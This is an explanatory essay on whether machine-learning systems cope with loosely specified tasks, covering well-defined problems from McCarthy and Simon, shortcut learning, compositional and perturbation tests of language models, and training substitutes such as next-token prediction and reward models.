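# Can machine-learning systems handle loosely specified tasks?

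## What makes a task well defined, and what counts as generalising?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. Many of its early successes were on tasks like assigning a photograph one of a fixed set of labels, where anyone who knows what the photograph shows can check the answer. Much ordinary work is not specified this clearly. A manager may say "deal with the invoices" without explaining further, or a client may ask for a house and give only a budget and some preferences about daylight. Whoever takes on the work has to settle what the task is, either beforehand or along the way.

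The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 experts reviewed evidence that appeared before December 2025, found AI systems highly proficient at "well-scoped" tasks. How much of that proficiency the manager and the client can expect depends on what makes a task well scoped, and on how far a system can move away from its examples and still do well. Computer scientists have argued about well-scoped problems since the 1950s. Statisticians have a precise but rather narrow account of how far learning extends beyond the examples.

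### Problems that come with a test

The phrase "well-defined problem" is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, used it for a problem where one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. A year later, John McCarthy made the definition exact in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* by requiring the test to confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the solution is wrong, the test may either reject it or run forever.

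Any such test is a computation, so McCarthy could restate problem-solving as working backwards from a computation's result to its input. Let $f_m$ be the function computed by the $m$-th Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer), and let $r$ be the desired result. Solving the problem means finding an input $g$ such that $f_m(g) = r$. For example, if $f_m$ checks proofs of a theorem and outputs 1 for a valid proof, then $r$ is 1 and $g$ is a valid proof. Trying every input always finds a solution if one exists, provided the computations are interleaved so that an endless one does not block the others. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. If no solution exists, the search never stops.

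A well-defined problem can still be too large to solve in practice. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky called all well-defined problems trivial "in one sense", since blind search eventually finds the answer, but he noted that the search would involve about $10^{40}$ move choices for checkers and $10^{120}$ for chess.

Minsky also considered a comparator, which is weaker than a test and only picks the better of two attempts. A comparator alone defines no goal, because it doesn't determine when an attempt is good enough. If its choices are transitive (A beats B and B beats C, so A beats C), one can still define progress and ask a machine to do its best within a time limit. Much loosely specified work has a comparator but no test. For example, an editor can often tell which of two drafts is better without being able to describe the finished article. Some modern training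 methods learn a score from such judgements.

McCarthy ended his paper by acknowledging that not every worthwhile problem is well defined. Sometimes, he wrote, there are more or less satisfactory answers, and no way to decide in reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. He was blunter in a 1982 commentary, where he said that his methods worked backwards from the test and used no common-sense knowledge, and that the idea had not seemed promising even when he wrote the paper in 1952. He had wanted to work on knowledge of facts but could not make those ideas definite enough, so he explored the more limited domain instead.

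### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, went back to the cases outside McCarthy's definition. He began with a complaint about the term. "Ill structured" is a leftover category, like "UFO", and covers whatever fails to be well structured. He therefore listed what people had asked of a well-structured problem:

- a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
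- a "problem space" that can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between;
- a representation of the possible moves from one state to another;
- room in that space, or in several such spaces, for any knowledge the solver may acquire;
- complete accuracy about the laws of nature, if the solver acts on the outside world;
- all of this with practicable amounts of computation and search.

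Designing a house meets almost none of the conditions for a well-defined task. At first there is no criterion for a good design. Nobody can list in advance all the materials an architect might consider (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides). Drawings and models predict the real building badly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

Chess has a similar difficulty, even though it looks well structured. A best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score and has to redefine its problem when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon came close to denying that well-structured problems exist. He held that problems in the world are ill structured, and that some become well structured when somebody prepares them for a solver.

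Simon's account of the architect differs from the two-stage process that remark suggests, in which someone first makes the loose problem precise and a solver then solves it. I think his account is the most useful part of the paper here.

Simon describes designing a house as a problem that is well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The architect starts from "design a house" and recalls a few things that any house needs, such as a floor area, a frame and a heating system. Thinking about the heating then brings to mind that it must hold 70 degrees Fahrenheit indoors when it is five below zero outside, and that the walls lose heat at a known rate. For a short while the architect has a well-structured problem, until the next component comes up and the problem changes again.

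When an architect works this way, a late decision can undo a requirement met earlier, and some requirements never come to mind. Simon quotes a description of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments settled the final details and met at round-table conferences because their requirements overlapped. A solver without a similar way to reconcile requirements can solve each part correctly and still produce the wrong overall design.

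Simon concluded that existing kinds of methods were enough for ill-structured problems, given a large store of knowledge and a way to recall the right part at the right moment. He presented this as a reason for optimism, but conceded that builders of AI systems had little experience with such stores.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same distinction. He argues that when people apply AI to an ill-structured problem, a human usually simplifies it first, and the machine solves what remains. He lists seventeen human contributions, from the training data to the wording of the request, and only one by the machine, adjusting its parameters. His best evidence is a medical study comparing a language model with physicians, in which the researchers had spent significant time refining the model's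 instructions. This supports his point, since careful instructions add structure to a problem. But his list combines two things, building a solver and structuring a particular problem. Engineers choose the number of layers in a network before anyone asks it to deal with invoices, and their choice does not determine what "deal with" means. Judging how a system handles a loose request requires knowing whether the system or a person filled the gaps in that request.

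### Learning from examples

Simon's solver depends on a store of knowledge, and in current systems most of that knowledge comes from training. A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights, are its parameters. Training changes the parameters so that the network makes fewer or smaller mistakes.

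In supervised learning, the standard case, the trainer supplies examples, each an input $x$ with its correct output $y$, and a loss function $\ell$, which gives a number for how bad a prediction is. The average loss is the sum of the losses on all the training examples, divided by the number of examples:

$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the parameters, $n$ for the number of examples, and $f_w(x_i)$ for the network's prediction on example $i$. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as minimising this average over sets of neural networks. The usual procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the average. In 1961, Minsky described the same kind of procedure for increasing a quantity, under the name "hill-climbing", and doubted that any single mechanism this simple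 would yield an efficient general problem-solver.

Nobody trains a network for the sake of its training examples. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on a fresh example:

$$L_\mu(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f_w(x),\, y)\big]$$

The distribution $\mu$ describes which examples can occur and how often each does. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, the trainer does not know $\mu$ and so cannot compute the expected loss $L_\mu$. The trainer instead uses the average loss on the training examples, $L_S$, assuming that these examples are drawn independently from $\mu$. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) defines the expected generalisation error as the difference $L_\mu - L_S$, averaged over the randomness in the data and the training.

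Suppose a firm trains a network on 1,000 invoices to mark those over 500 euros, with a loss of 1 for a wrong mark and 0 for a right one. If the network gets 20 wrong, its average loss is 0.02. If it would get 5 per cent wrong among all invoices of that kind, its expected loss is 0.05, and the gap between the two losses is 0.03. Somebody has to know the right marks and decide what counts as a mistake before these losses can be calculated. The loss function serves the same purpose as McCarthy's test, but it can also express degrees of error.

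Even good examples do not determine a single pattern. In *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (Nautilus, 2016), Jesse Dunietz describes a number puzzle that divided his aunt's office. Its first three lines turn 1 and 4 into 5, 2 and 5 into 12, and 3 and 6 into 21. One can multiply the first number by one more than the second, or add both numbers to the previous line's result. Both rules fit these three lines, but the first gives 96 on the last line and the second gives 40. Dunietz connects this with David Wolpert's 1996 "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that is good at some patterns must be bad at others. How a system handles an unfamiliar case therefore depends on both the data and the biases its designers built in.

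A language model is a neural network that first learns, in a stage called pretraining, to predict the next piece of text. Nobody needs to label the examples, because the text already contains the next piece. This task has a well-defined loss, but people then use the model on tasks that have no written loss, such as drafting contracts and planning holidays. Developers reduce the mismatch between pretraining and these uses with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

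Such a model becomes an agent when developers give it tools, like a browser or a command line, and let it act in several steps. The harness is the software that gives the model its context and runs its actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that "agent" has no widely accepted definition. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition planning, adapting over several uncertain steps, and acting on the environment with little or no human oversight. Wrong guesses can do more harm without oversight, because an agent that misreads a request may make a payment before anyone can stop it, while a chatbot would only produce a useless paragraph.

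### Four meanings of "generalise"

In the textbook sense set out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a system generalises when its performance on the training examples carries over to new examples from the same distribution. For the invoice network, the new examples would be next month's invoices from the usual suppliers. The two formulas above describe only this case.

A shifted distribution is harder to reason about. The firm takes on suppliers abroad who write 1.200,00 for twelve hundred and put the total on the second page. The task is the same, but these invoices are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training examples in a way that matters. A low average error on the training examples is now a much weaker guide to how well the system will handle them. Minsky made a similar point when he wrote that simple learning systems are useful only in recurrent situations.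 He thought such systems needed pattern recognition to link new situations to old ones.

A system may also face a new task. For example, the invoices are familiar, but the network must now identify which ones the firm has paid twice, which it was never trained to do. In the notation above, $\ell$ and the correct outputs have changed. With a language model, a description in words can replace a new training set. It is often hard to establish whether the task is really new, because the model's training data may cover a large part of the internet and include a very similar task.

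Finally, the system may have to work out the aim. The instruction "Deal with the invoices" specifies no correct outputs and no loss function $\ell$, so no one can compute an average loss until someone decides what a good result would be. This makes the task harder both to do and to evaluate.

How precisely a task is specified and how familiar it is are separate sources of difficulty. A system could cope well with a vague request about familiar paperwork but fail on an exact request about an unfamiliar format.

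### What a request can leave loose

Recent work on agents identifies which parts of a task can be loosely specified. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes the goal (the intended final state and what the agent should deliver), the context (the inputs, sources and surroundings it needs) and the constraints (what it may do, whose approval it needs and what it must leave intact). Each can be missing or ambiguous, with several reasonable readings. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) divides tasks slightly differently. It separates inputs from context, counts thresholds as constraints, and includes success criteria in the goal.

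The success test should count as a separate, fourth item because a person can know exactly what they want, such as a speech that makes the wedding guests laugh, and still have no test to apply before the wedding. McCarthy's definition depends on this item in particular.

The invoice example shows what the solver must supply as these parts are removed. If the request is "list the invoices over 500 euros", the March folder is open on the desk and everyone in the office counts totals with tax, the solver only has to read and compare, and anyone can check the list. If the folder is closed, the solver must also find out which invoices the manager means. If the office has no custom about tax, the solver must choose whether to include it. An invoice for 450 euros plus 20 per cent tax comes to 540 euros, so it belongs on the list only if tax is included. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment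 through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a request is underspecified relative to its context, so the same words can be enough in one setting and too little in another.

"List the large invoices" still asks for a list, but the solver must now choose the cut-off that decides which invoices belong on it. Dropping the size altogether gives "List the invoices", which is a complete but different request. Pu and colleagues had to screen for this when they deleted details from tasks. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, which is a new task that can be answered without the missing detail.

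The request "Tell me which invoices need attention" does not specify a purpose. A sensible clerk could justify listing overdue invoices, duplicates, or invoices with a suspicious change of bank account.

The request "deal with the invoices" does not even include the list. The solver must choose between paying, filing, disputing and forwarding, then find the right account and the right approver. The manager has not said whether the solver may spend money, nor what the finished job looks like. Some of these questions will only come up during the work, as they did for Simon's architect. For example, the second invoice may turn out to be a copy of the first, in which case the solver also has to call the supplier.

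Asking the manager helps if the manager has an answer. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark an answer always exists, because every loose request is derived from a full specification that the graders keep. Simon's client, however, still hasn't decided on all the goals for the house after all the conversations with the architect, and perhaps can't until there are drawings to look at. A system that is good at recovering a hidden specification may or may not be good at helping someone form one.

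Looseness is easy to confuse with length, difficulty or novelty. If the exact request covered 40,000 invoices, it would be longer but no looser. Finding which of 60 unpaid invoices add up exactly to an unexplained bank transfer is hard, with about $10^{18}$ combinations to consider, yet anyone with a calculator can check a proposed answer in a minute. Putting the invoices in a notation that somebody invented last week would make an exact request new, but it would still be exact. "Put these two invoices somewhere sensible" is short, easy and familiar, but it is loose because it leaves open what "sensible" means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tasks that most experts at the time thought were beyond general-purpose AI, including multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight. The projects are on the list because of their length and the mathematics because of its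 novelty, so a system could overcome both limits without getting any better at guessing where the two invoices should go.

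## Do neural networks learn rules, or only the patterns in their training data?

The invoice network that marks totals over 500 euros could score well in more than one way. It might find the total and compare it with 500. Or, if most of the large invoices in its training set came from one machinery supplier, it might mark anything with that supplier's logo. Either method could do well on next month's invoices, so the firm could not tell from the score which one the network had learned. It would find out when that supplier sent a small invoice, such as 12 euros for a gasket, because only a network relying on the logo would mark it.

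Comparing totals is a rule because it gives the right mark on any invoice, whereas the logo is a pattern that happened to hold in the examples. A loosely specified task requires the solver to extend what it knows to cases that nobody described, so it matters whether networks tend to learn rules or patterns. There is good evidence that they can learn either, and the clearest evidence comes from networks whose training data the researchers knew completely.

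### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a method like relying on the logo a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to go by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the alternatives, so the network had no way to infer what its trainers intended.

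Designers can rule out some shortcuts in advance. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local features everywhere in a picture, could not have used position in this way. But designers have to think of the shortcut first, and some are hard to foresee. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, yet did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data will solve the problem, since even very large datasets contain systematic biases. Animals take shortcuts too, and the researchers describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

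In the pneumonia case, the data rewarded the shortcut because knowing the hospital improved the predictions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied cases where the data permit a good solution, but training may or may not find it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same test score. The term applies to the procedure, not the request, so a procedure can be underspecified even when the task has an exact loss function and a complete set of labels.

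In an experiment with photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

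They found something similar in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten copies of the network differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. For two of the copies, the researchers compared the predicted risk of disease with how often patients had it. This relationship was almost identical for both copies on the four familiar camera types but differed on the fifth, so the usual test would have given a clinic no reason to prefer either copy.

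A test drawn from the training distribution cannot show whether a network has learned the intended rule. Researchers have to test the network on data from a different distribution or examine its internal computations.

### Recombining known words

Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "jump" can follow the command "jump twice" without further instruction. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do the same. Their test, SCAN, consists of short commands that the network must translate into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the networks got over 99 per cent of the test commands right.

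They then included "jump" in the training set only as a single word, while the other verbs still appeared in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. In a similar test with "turn left", the score was about 90 per cent, probably because the training answers to many other commands still included the action of turning left. In a third test, the networks trained on short action sequences and had to produce longer ones, and the best score was about 21 per cent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of relying on scale, had long predicted such failures.

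Five years later the same two researchers got a network to pass the "jump" test by changing how it was trained. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they replaced the single fixed language with a long series of small exercises in which the words changed meaning from one exercise to the next. Each exercise gave a few worked examples, followed by new combinations to interpret. Memorising what "jump" meant was useless, so the network had to take the meanings from the examples and recombine them. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1 per cent, but it still failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had trained on.

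The 2018 failure was thus not a limit on neural networks in general. But the researchers fixed it by training the network on exercise after exercise that rewarded recombination. Training did not vary length in the same way, and the network did not generalise across length. This fits the modest view that such a network learns a procedure that works across whatever its training varied, but not necessarily beyond that.

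### Inside a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further and worked out the procedure their network used. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they studied a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 100 and 20 make 120, so the answer is 7. The training data contained about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

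The network first memorised the training pairs, soon answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

By examining the weights and internal values, the authors found that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle, much as one can add hours on a clock face:

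1. It turns each input number into a position on a circle. For an input $a$ it represents $\cos(2\pi k a/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/113)$, for a handful of whole numbers $k$, called frequencies. It does the same for the other input, $b$.

2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the position of the sum. This is the school identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, together with the matching one for the sine. The network never needs a separate step for the remainder, since going past 113 simply brings it round the circle again.

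3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight on frequency $k$. Only the correct answer gets the full score of 1 at every frequency, and the network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 times 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer gets −0.99.

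Experiments on the network supported this account. Removing the frequencies it was thought to use ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm. The circuit grew gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only late in training, when pressure towards small weights had cleared those answers away. So a network can hold a pattern and a rule at the same time, and its test accuracy may not reflect the rule for a long while.

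This is strong evidence that a network can learn a rule, but the task used only the numbers 0 to 112, and the network cannot take even 113 as an input. D'Amour's point about multiple solutions also applies to rules. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes in design led networks to learn a different procedure for the same sums.

### Familiar problems with something changed

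Language models are much larger, and most researchers test them by their outputs. A common method is to take a problem that models solve well, change a detail that should not matter to anyone who knows the rule, and see whether the score falls.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked the then-current GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, to follow a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 10, 36 plus 45 is 81. In base 9 it is 82, because 6 and 5 make one nine with two left over. The procedure is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models understood the changed conditions.

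The models usually did better than chance under the new conditions but clearly worse than under the familiar ones, so they were neither purely reciting nor applying a rule that works equally well in any base. The authors acknowledge that people would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, so the gap alone does not distinguish the models from someone who knows how to add. In a related dispute over letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the difficulty was in counting positions, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when allowed to write and run code.

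Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to easier problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new questions. They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. The answer is 31 dollars. The hardest version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25 per cent discount on bills over ten dollars, which reduces the answer to 18 dollars.

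A final version adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's were "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. Four of them show the range (accuracy in per cent):

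| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The second column, which attracted much of the attention, only weakly supports this. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected to the statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions.

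Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows some questions to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and that this could account for four of the eight changes. One small model, Phi-2, had no significant drop when it could write its solution as a program and have a computer do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not always do the sums. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

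Their reanalysis does not apply to the irrelevant clauses, where the drops in accuracy are far too large to be due to chance. Giving the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the distracting clause, did not prevent the drops in the stronger models. But some of these questions test more than arithmetic. One asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably think that the person mentioned it for a reason and wanted the cost of what was left, as both OpenAI models did. An irrelevant clause can make a well-defined question slightly loose, and a model that fails such a question may have guessed its purpose wrongly, though this does not explain failures on the kiwi question.

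These scores are from 2024, and later results are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, altered in several ways. Of these models, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting text, and the stronger ones mostly coped with rewording and format changes. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on harder problems, taken from an AI mathematics competition, after changes such as renamed variables, typing errors and irrelevant information. These examples show that such failures still happen, but not how common they are.

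### Puzzles that grow

Several of the same researchers at Apple then tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). These models write out long working, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present.

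The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers also tested non-reasoning versions of the last two. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Around that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, even though their output limits allowed more.

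In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised two objections that became widely known. The first was that nobody can get six or more pairs across in a boat for three, yet the original study counted these unsolvable cases as failures, which was a design error. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models already fail with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

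The other objection was about length. Lawsen estimated ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger towers. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens. Lawsen agreed that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models cut their answers short even when they had tokens left. He cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

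That may explain some failures, but a model that makes an illegal move has not merely stopped early, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at about move 40. A constant error rate doesn't fit the results well either. A model that made an average of one error every forty moves at every size would finish a five-disk tower less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always finished it. It seems to have been less reliable on larger towers from early in the solution. In one comparison, it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

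Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could produce the rule, though they may have recalled it rather than worked it out. Shojaee and colleagues noted in their reply that many textbooks contain programs for the puzzle.

In perhaps the most informative experiment in this dispute, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution procedure and asked them only to carry it out. Even with the procedure, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before, so discovering the rule was not the main obstacle. Calling this a failure of *reasoning* is unhelpful, since a person who understands the puzzle perfectly might also lose track while writing out a thousand moves by hand. *LEAD* (2026) also puts the best strategy in the prompt,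 and has the model write down the state of the puzzle after each move. This separates choosing a wrong move from choosing a right one and recording the result incorrectly.

For practical work, it matters that an agent can run the program it writes. Shojaee and colleagues excluded this to measure what the model does unaided, so we can't infer much from their results about whether an agent with a command line could move the disks. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model that can state a procedure will follow it reliably through a long job, and many steps in a loosely specified job cannot be handed to a program.

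### When nobody outside knows the training data

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suspected that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but could not check because the models' developers do not publish their training data. The same problem affects nearly every test of a commercial model. If the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, a high score may measure memory.

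One way to check whether a model is relying on problems it saw in training is to compare its results on older and newer ones. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, recounts that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Shojaee and colleagues found a smaller drop in a school mathematics competition, where models did worse on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 paper, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. Neither comparison is conclusive, since later problems can differ in other ways, but a sharp drop exactly at the training cutoff is hard to explain unless the model had seen the earlier problems.

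Researchers can also alter the problems to test whether a model has learned a rule. If a score falls when only the names change, the original score overstated what the model could do. A steady score is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a rule or its training may have included the altered problems too. Mirzadeh and colleagues published the templates for GSM-Symbolic, which anyone can use to generate thousands of practice questions. A later model's high score on GSM-Symbolic is therefore weaker evidence of rule learning than the same score would have been in 2024.

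The alternative is to train models from scratch, as Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained small language models to perform operations on strings of letters, such as shifting every letter along the alphabet or rotating the string, and had the models write out their steps. They then varied the operations, the length of the strings and the format of the question. The models were essentially perfect on familiar combinations of operations but got almost nothing right on new ones, often while writing plausible-looking steps. A little extra training on the new combinations fixed this, which suggests that the models had slightly extended their patterns and had not found the general rule.

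The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning depends largely on staying close to the training data. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that such small models, working on such mechanical puzzles, have little chance to do what people mean by reasoning, such as abandoning one approach for another. He has a point, because the study does not show how far a model trained on much of the internet can depart from its examples. It does show convincingly that writing out steps does not prove a model has learned a rule. So far, researchers have rarely had both a commercial-size model and full knowledge of its training data.

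All of these tests also need a right answer that still holds after the question is altered. Oliver has 190 kiwis whatever their size, so a marker can mark 185 as wrong. If someone changes a supplier's name in "deal with the invoices", the right response may change, because the firm may have a dispute with one supplier and a standing agreement with the other. This method gives the clearest evidence about whether a model has learned rules or patterns, but it is hard to use on loosely specified tasks, where a wrong pattern would also be hardest to notice.

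## How can a system be trained for a task that nobody can define exactly?

Nobody has a score for "deal with the invoices", so developers cannot train a network on it directly. Instead, they train it on a substitute task that has a score, and hope that a model that does well on the substitute will also do well on the job. The main substitutes, each of which leaves out part of the job, are predicting text, scoring well with a model of human preferences, reaching a known answer, and meeting a written list of criteria.

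### Predicting the next piece of text

Pretraining uses the simplest substitute. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a letter reads "Please pay within thirty days". If the model gave "days" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and if it gave 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

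Nobody writes translation or bookkeeping into this loss, but ordinary text is full of small tasks. A phrasebook, for example, lists phrases with their translations. To predict the tenth line, a model has to infer the pattern from the first nine. A model that has learned to do this can often do the same with a list that a user types. Given "1.200,00 → 1200.00", "3.450,50 → 3450.50" and then "780,25 →", it will probably continue with "780.25", without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made it widely known in 2020. Lists like the phrasebook's resemble the exercises with changing word meanings that Lake and Baroni built, but they occur naturally in the training text.

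In-context learning is useful for loosely specified work because a user can give examples of a task without being able to describe it. The examples can still fit more than one rule, as they did in the number puzzle that divided Dunietz's aunt's office.

The drawback of this substitute is that likely text is not always useful. After "Deal with the invoices", a likely next line is "Call the plumber", because the sentence looks like part of a to-do list. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, noticed that base models, which have had only pretraining, often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples. Yet the same models solved hard mathematics problems when given enough attempts. A model can evidently have an ability that it rarely uses, and much of the later training is meant to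 make the model use such abilities more often.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers can also turn Minsky's comparator into a number. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, many times over, and fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of somebody preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

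$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model might score two replies to a customer whose parcel is late, giving reply A a 2 and reply B a 1. It then predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, when someone chooses A, and 1.31 when someone chooses B. If 90 per cent of people prefer A, training widens the gap between the scores towards 2.2.

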